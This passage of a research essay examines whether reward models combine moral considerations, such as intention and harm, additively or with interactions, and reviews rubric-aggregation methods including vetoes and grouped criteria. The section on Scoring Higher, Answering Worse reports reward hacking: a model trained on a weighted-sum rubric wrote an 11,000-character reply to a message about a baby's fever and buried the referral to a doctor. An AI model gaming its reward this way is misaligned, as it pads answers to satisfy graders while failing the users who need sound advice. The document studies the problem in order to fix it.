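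No one seems to have published a factorial test of whether reward models combine moral considerations, such as intention and harm, the way people do. Most related work measures accuracy. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested reward models on pairs of texts in which one was morally better. Five well-regarded models gave the higher score to the action that followed a social norm in 88% to 95% of short stories. On ETHICS, a set of examples built around several moral theories, they scored the better text higher in 70% to 75% of pairs.

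As with additive models, high accuracy is weak evidence of how these models combine considerations. The scores also depended heavily on the prompt. INF-ORM-70B got only 39% of a set of everyday moral judgments right under the standard prompt, but over 99% when the prompt told it what to look for. Anyone who ran a factorial test with a single prompt could therefore mistake an effect of the prompt's format for an interaction between considerations.

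Ghazaryan and Dönmez also found that leading reward models preferred text that went against stereotypes of race and religion, but preferred text that agreed with stereotypes of gender and profession. These opposite preferences cancelled out when averaged, so the overall bias was close to zero.

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which examines chatbot refusals, comes closest to a factorial study with both people and reward models. In it, 480 people played a chatbot user with either a harmless or a malicious motive. The chatbot complied fully, complied partly by giving only general information, or refused in one of three ways. The motive made almost no difference to how much participants approved of a refusal, and they preferred full compliance either way. Partial compliance drew less than half the negative reactions of a flat refusal, but the six reward models tested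 undervalued it.

This is evidence that the reward models misjudged how much people like one kind of response. It is weak evidence about moral judgment, because the participants were rating a service as its users. A bystander might care a great deal about the motive. If so, ratings collected only from users would not show the interaction, and no reward model could learn it from them.

### Tests of language models

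Other studies compare people's moral choices with those of language models, from which developers build reward models. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) described eight kidney patients, one for every combination of age (30 or 70), drinking (rare or frequent) and health (healthy or in remission from skin cancer). It compared the models' choices with those of 289 people between all 28 pairs of patients.

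People generally cared more about age than about drinking, but they preferred an old, healthy patient who rarely drank to a young patient who drank often and had had cancer. Two DeepSeek models always favored the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always favored the patient who rarely drank. Dickerson and colleagues conclude that people combine the attributes more flexibly than these models do.

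The rankings do not show that people and models use different rules, because adding points with different weights can produce both patterns. Suppose youth is worth 4 points, rare drinking 3 and good health 2. An old patient who rarely drinks and is in good health then beats a young patient with neither advantage by 5 points to 4, as people judged. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, the young patient wins by 4 to 3, as in DeepSeek's choices. One sign of an interaction would be a weaker preference for youth among patients who had had cancer than among healthy ones. The design allows that comparison, but Dickerson and colleagues compare rankings instead.

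They also fine-tuned language models on 30 choices from each of 132 people in a similar task. The best model's accuracy on the same people's other choices rose from 58.0% to 76.7%, close to the 77.6% of a simple decision tree. The language model and the decision tree can both represent interactions between considerations, but we can't tell whether that helped without the accuracy of a plain sum for comparison.

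Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, changed one fact at a time in dilemmas about breaking a moral rule. People were 12 percentage points more willing to break the rule for a relative than for a stranger, 11 points more willing when the dilemma described the victims' suffering vividly, and 8 points more willing when it made the benefits of breaking the rule explicit. Most of the 22 language models responded most strongly to the explicit benefits.

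Models that agreed with people more often on the original dilemmas did not always react more like people to the changes. GPT-4o mini agreed with people on 65% of the original dilemmas, and an older model, OpenHermes 2.5, on only 35%. Yet OpenHermes's shifts followed people's more closely for two of the three changes. For the vivid descriptions, for instance, the correlation with people's shifts across dilemmas was .61 for OpenHermes and .50 for GPT-4o mini.

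These correlations are relevant to interactions, because they measure whether the dilemmas where a change matters more to people are also the ones where it matters more to models. But the human data are noisy. If Sauter and Schirmer divided their 132 participants evenly, about 33 people saw each version of a dilemma. The standard error of a shift in one dilemma would then be about 12 percentage points, as large as the average shifts, so even a model that reacted exactly as people do could get a low correlation.

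In an experiment reported in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), people gave an average moral rating of 2.56 to someone who always pays off debts before buying things for themselves. When the purchase was food for their children instead, the rating fell to −0.32. GPT-4o mini's ratings were 3.70 and 3.81. People seem to think that paying debts first is admirable unless someone goes hungry as a result, and the model either failed to detect this condition or gave it no weight. The comparison uses one pair of stories and an old, small model, so newer systems may well do better.

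*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) presents models with up to 10,000 Moral Machine-style dilemmas but compares them with people only on the nine average effects. A model could match all nine and still penalize a child as much as an adult for crossing on red.

Scoring stories like the four about the coffee with a reward model would take far less work than asking people about them. The model gives the same text the same score every time, so fifty stories in four versions each require only 200 scores per prompt format. A researcher could then compare the interaction in those scores with the interaction in the log-odds of people's choices between the same texts.

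## Reward models that do more than add

If such a test shows that a reward model misses an interaction people would stand by, developers have to change the model's features or its formula. They can keep adding the scores but include features for the interactions, assume only that a better score on one criterion never lowers the overall score, imitate the steps people report taking, or change how rubric scores combine.

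### Adding features for the interactions

Shi and Knox keep the weighted sum and put any nonlinearity in the features. The designer can add a combined feature for any interaction they can name, such as the one for young kidney patients with children, and anyone can read its weight. In Agrawal and colleagues' 2019 study of the Moral Machine, six features for the type of dilemma closed most of the gap between the additive model and the neural network.

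Fitting a sum also takes relatively few answers from people. Each answer rules out some of the possible weights, and Shi and Knox pick questions that cut the remaining possibilities roughly in half. Even if every question halved them exactly, estimating each weight to one part in a hundred would take between six and seven questions, so twenty weights would need about 130.

The trouble starts when the designer doesn't know which considerations interact and adds a product for every pair. With $n$ features there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and the number of triples grows faster still:

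| Features | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (kidney patients) | 10 | 10 |
| 20 (Moral Machine characters) | 190 | 1,140 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 |
| 768 (a language model's summary of a statement) | 294,528 | 75,202,816 |

A model with a weight for each of 20 features and each pair of features has 210 weights, so it needs about 1,400 questions instead of 130. The questions are also harder to write. Shi and Knox invent pairs of trips that differ in whatever way the method requires, but two trips can't differ in the product of two features without also differing in at least one of those features.

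They report no test of their framework with people. It includes a step for choosing features but none for finding out which features interact, so a designer would have to learn that another way, such as from a factorial experiment. With only a few considerations and one or two known interactions, adding extra features is probably the easiest solution.

### Assuming only that more is never worse

Kitch and Shah avoid having to name the interactions. Their algorithm looks for a function $f$ from the scores on the criteria to the overall score, and requires only that $f$ never falls when a criterion rises. Among all such functions, it chooses the one that minimizes

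$$\text{average of } (f(x) - y)^2 \; + \; \lambda \times \text{average of } (f(x) - g(x))^2.$$

Here $x$ is the set of scores on the criteria, $y$ is the overall score that the evaluator gave, and $g$ is a linear function that the algorithm fits at the same time as $f$. The first term penalizes errors on the data, and the second penalizes distance from a linear model. The function $f$ can take any increasing shape if $\lambda$ is 0 and is linear if $\lambda$ is infinite. The algorithm tries twenty values of $\lambda$ on three quarters of the data, keeps the one whose fit best predicts the other quarter, and then refits $f$ to all the data.

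If a combination of scores is missing from the data, the algorithm gives it the midpoint of the range that the other combinations allow. For example, if the highest fitted score among combinations that are no better on any criterion is 4, and the lowest among those that are no worse on any criterion is 8, the missing combination gets 6.

A function of this kind can represent a threshold or a veto but not a reversal, so the method has to score a warm lie at least as high as a cold one, even if people judge the warm lie to be worse.

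Kitch and Shah prove that when evaluators add, their algorithm's worst-case error is at most a modest multiple of linear regression's. If evaluators don't add, the error still shrinks toward zero as data accumulate, provided every combination has some chance of appearing. But with many criteria, the guaranteed error shrinks slowly. Ignoring smaller terms, halving it takes 4 times as much data with two criteria, 64 times as much with six, and about a million times as much with twenty. The error may shrink faster on real data, but the method is poorly suited to long rubrics.

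The 69% reduction in removable error on Tripadvisor is for reviews from 2019. The average squared error in predicting a guest's overall rating was 0.245 for linear regression and 0.217 for the new algorithm. Kitch and Shah estimate that about 0.204 of each is noise, which leaves removable error of 0.041 for the linear model and 0.013 for theirs. They estimated the noise by fitting the best increasing function to the test ratings themselves, which underestimates it, so the true percentage may be higher. In reviews by business travelers, couples and families, the reduction was between 54% and 61%. The fitted function also captures a pattern that a linear model would miss. With the other criteria at three stars, raising service from one star to two changed the fitted rating a lot, but raising it from four to five changed it very little.

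Academic reviewers' ratings provide clearer evidence of an interaction. Kitch and Shah analyzed 75,859 reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference where reviewers rate each paper's soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4, then give an overall rating from 0 to 10. One more point on a criterion raised the overall rating by about 0.4 when the other criteria were at 1 or 2, but by about 1.2 when they were at 3 or 4. The algorithm set $\lambda$ to 0, and the purely linear version predicted held-out reviews worst. Three criteria with four levels make only 64 combinations, so there were enough data for a completely flexible fit. Rescaling the overall rating might remove some of this interaction, since every criterion raised the rating at every level.

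### Learning the steps people report

Half of the participants in the kidney interviews described thresholds or other nonlinear steps. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, build a model around such steps. First, an editing rule turns each feature into a number of points. The rule might ignore waits of under five years, or give less for each further dependent. Then the model adds the points and compares the totals:

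$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\left(\sum_i h_i(a_i) - \sum_i h_i(b_i)\right).$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the values of feature $i$ for the two patients, $h_i$ is the editing rule for that feature, and $\sigma$ is the logistic curve from the Bradley–Terry formula. The method learns the editing rules from a person's choices and requires each rule to be monotonic.

So far this is an additive rule with rescaled features. To allow interactions, Cousins and colleagues let the editing rules depend on one other feature of the same patient. The model can then give points for children only if the patient is young. It still gives each patient a single score, so it can't reproduce choices that go in a circle, like those between Ann, Ben and Carl.

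Cousins and colleagues tested the model on kidney choices by 15 people in one study and 40 in another, and on five simulated people who followed rules from the interviews. They fitted each person separately, using 70% of the choices, and predicted the rest:

| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing rules, then a sum | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression (a plain weighted sum) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
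| Additive model with smooth curves | 87% | 84% | 88% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The editing rules beat the plain sum by four points for the simulated people, who were built to use thresholds, but by at most one point for real people. This is consistent with the small gain from squared terms in Wojtowicz and colleagues' kidney data. Real people may use thresholds less strictly than they say, or the thresholds may rarely change which patient they choose.

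The rules the model learned are more interesting than its accuracy. In one participant's rules, the first dependent mattered far more than the second, and years of life gained counted only if the patient had no dependents. A plain sum missed both patterns. But the model predicted 78% of this person's choices and the sum 76%, and each figure varied by four or five points depending on how the researchers split the data, so the difference can't establish that the rules are right. A better test would be to show the participant the rules and ask whether they look familiar.

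The table supports the common objection that flexible models overfit. On real choices, the smooth curves, the neural network and both kinds of tree all did worse than the plain sum. The smooth curves scored three to five points below it, even though they can at least approximate any threshold that an editing rule can represent. The main difference is probably that the editing rules can't reverse direction to fit accidents in the data. Kitch and Shah's penalty has a similar effect, because it pulls the function toward a straight line unless the data justify a departure. Overfitting is therefore a reason to restrict a flexible model, and more than one restriction still allows thresholds and interactions.

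Critics also object that flexible models are harder to inspect. This is true of Kitch and Shah's method, which produces no weights. They plot the effect of one criterion with the others held fixed, but with six criteria and five levels there are 3,125 ways to fix the other five. They also calculate how much each criterion improves the predictions on average, and attribute 47% of the predictive power in the ICLR reviews to the contribution criterion. Editing rules are easier to read, since each is a curve on a small graph. A linear model's weights are also easy to read but can misrepresent what people value, as when honesty and warmth mattered equally but the fitted weights differed tenfold.

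### Changing how rubric scores combine

Developers who use rubrics already have separate marks for each criterion, so they can change the formula that combines them without collecting new judgments from people. Two older methods also go beyond simple addition. Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024 adding the logarithms of preference probabilities, which heavily penalizes a response for doing very badly in one respect. Other developers train a separate model to score harm, then maximize helpfulness while keeping harm below a limit. That limit usually applies to average harm across responses, so it doesn't rule out an occasional very harmful one.

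Gunjal and colleagues compared their weighted sum with what they call implicit aggregation, in which the judge reads the whole rubric, including labels such as "essential" or "optional", and gives the response one rating from 1 to 10. Implicit aggregation produced the best results overall, and they describe fixed weighted sums as potentially brittle. Training on the judge's rating without a rubric did considerably worse, so the criteria themselves still mattered. The importance labels did not seem to matter. A model trained without them scored 38.8% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, while one trained with them scored 37.2%.

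An overall rating can reflect any way the judge combines the criteria, but the developer no longer knows which way that is. Kitch and Shah's method can help identify it. They fitted it to reviews of the same conference papers by people and by two language models. For the same criterion scores, the overall ratings implied by GPT-4o's reviews and by people's reviews typically differed by about 1 point on a ten-point scale. For Llama 3.1 70B, the difference was about 2.3 points. Part of this could be due to leniency rather than a different way of combining criteria, and both models are old. Still, a developer who lets a judge combine the criteria should check the judge in this way.

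*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports the most direct test of the formula. The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to answer medical questions, and kept the wording of the criteria fixed while changing how they combined. They measured coverage, which is the score on detailed criteria like those used in training, and appropriateness, which is the score on physicians' criteria that they had held back. A language model did the scoring:

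| Reward in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria in groups, each all-or-nothing | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Rewritten groups with partial credit | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| One rewritten group for everything | 33.5 | 36.9 |

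With the weighted sum, the model learned to collect easy points. In reply to a message saying only that a baby had a fever, it wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral to a doctor. Length alone was not the problem, since halving the maximum length in training made answers 42% shorter but raised appropriateness only to 27.1.

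Grouping criteria changes how much each one contributes to the reward. Suppose a group has four equally weighted criteria, which the model meets independently of one another. Under a sum, a given improvement in reliability on one criterion always raises the expected reward by the same amount. If the group instead gives the same total reward only when all four criteria are met, that improvement raises the expected reward by half as much when the model meets each of the others half the time, and by nearly three times as much when it meets each of them 90% of the time. The model therefore gains little from meeting one easy criterion in a group that it otherwise fails. People may judge promises similarly, giving very little credit to someone who keeps a promise to return a borrowed car but breaks a promise to return it undamaged.

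In the last three rows, partial credit for each group did about as well as all-or-nothing scoring, so the all-or-nothing rule probably isn't what helps. Putting everything in one group weakened training because the method compares several responses to the same prompt, and in about two thirds of cases they all got the same reward. The language model had nothing to learn from in those cases.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) earlier found that judges with a rubric preferred the trained model while judges without one preferred the original, and attributed this to rubrics that leave out important kinds of failure. Both explanations seem to be partly right. Grouping the unchanged criteria raised appropriateness by 8.9 points, and removing the failure clauses, which name further ways to fail, lowered the rewritten version's score by 2.3 points.

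None of these rewards restored appropriateness to its starting level. Training the model to imitate example answers, with no reward, raised it to 66.3, but the model then did worse on medical and science exams. Grouping the unchanged criteria helped much less in science, where the criteria require whole derivations. On a research-question test that rewards breadth, the weighted sum scored 62.9 and the rewritten groups scored 61.1. If people want an answer to cover as much as possible, adding up the points describes how they judge it quite well.

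Fan and colleagues address a different fault, which is that criteria with equal weights can influence the total unequally. They estimate a typical low and a typical high score from the current group of responses, cut off anything outside that range, and then add the scores. This ranked responses more accurately than the other methods they tried. However, they count a ranking as correct if responses that meet more criteria come first, which is itself an additive standard. Their method makes the sum more reliable, but they don't test whether people want the criteria to be added.

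### Vetoes, soft penalties and trade-offs

In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) list several departures from simply adding scores. A veto cancels all other credit if a response fails a critical criterion. One of their vetoes gives zero to any response that opens by praising the user's question or that praises itself. Saturation gives less and less credit for further improvement on a criterion the response already meets well, like the cap on helpfulness in the honesty example. Interaction terms let two criteria strengthen or weaken each other. Their trained model's average score across seven tests rose from 65.3 to 70.5, but they also changed the rubrics, the data and the order of training, so the gain is weak evidence for the formula.

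Later work uses vetoes in a similar way. The reward in *CARE* (2026) is

$$r_{\text{veto}} = r \times s_1 \times s_2 \times \dots \times s_m,$$

where $r$ is the ordinary rubric reward and each $s$ is 1 if the response respects a hard constraint and 0 if it breaks it. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which concerns questions about images, gives partial credit for good features but cancels it if the judge confirms a serious error. These formulas express the view that some wrongs cannot be offset, at least within one response.

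The harm a veto does depends on how often the judge is wrong. Suppose a response respects five hard constraints, and the judge has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a breach of each. If the errors are independent, the response loses its whole reward 23% of the time. If the reward were a sum, each error would remove only one criterion's share.

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, tested a softer version. They map which criteria depend on others, so that good use of evidence, for example, earns full credit only if the facts are right. If the judge gives a criterion a probability $p$ of being met, and the criterion it depends on a probability $q$, the adjusted probability is

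$$p \times \bigl(q + (1 - q)\lambda\bigr).$$

In this formula, $\lambda$ is the share of the credit that remains if the prerequisite fails. It is 0.6 for a weak dependency, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 if the criterion doesn't apply without the prerequisite. For a strong dependency with $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.5$, the result is 0.54. A strict rule with a cut-off at 0.5 would give 0.9 if $q$ were 0.51 and 0 if it were 0.49.

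Across tests in medicine, writing and law, a model trained with a plain sum averaged 66.4, one trained with the strict rule 64.0, and one trained with the soft rule 72.6. A second model showed almost the same pattern. The strict rule did worse than adding in these tests, although all-or-nothing groups did better than adding in the medical experiment. One possible reason is that the judge there gave a single verdict on each group, so its errors on separate criteria couldn't multiply. The soft rule's main drawback is that a person or program has to map the dependencies for every prompt.

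Even with a perfect judge, a veto misrepresents people who make trade-offs. Most participants in the war dilemmas chose a compromise at least once. A reward that gave zero to any plan that killed civilians would rate a plan that killed a few the same as one that killed millions. Suppose one answer to a user is worth 0.9 but contains a slight exaggeration, while another is worth 0.2 and contains none. A veto gives the first answer zero, so the second scores higher. If people would take only 0.3 off for the exaggeration, they would prefer the first by 0.6 to 0.2. If every answer the model writes contains some exaggeration, they all score zero, and training can't favor the least exaggerated.

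A developer can find out which rule fits by keeping the breach the same and gradually improving the rest of the answer. People who treat the breach as a veto will reject the answer however good it becomes, while people who make trade-offs will accept it at some point. The developer should repeat this with breaches of different severity, because someone may accept an exaggeration if the rest of the answer is good enough, but still reject any answer that includes an invented medical study.
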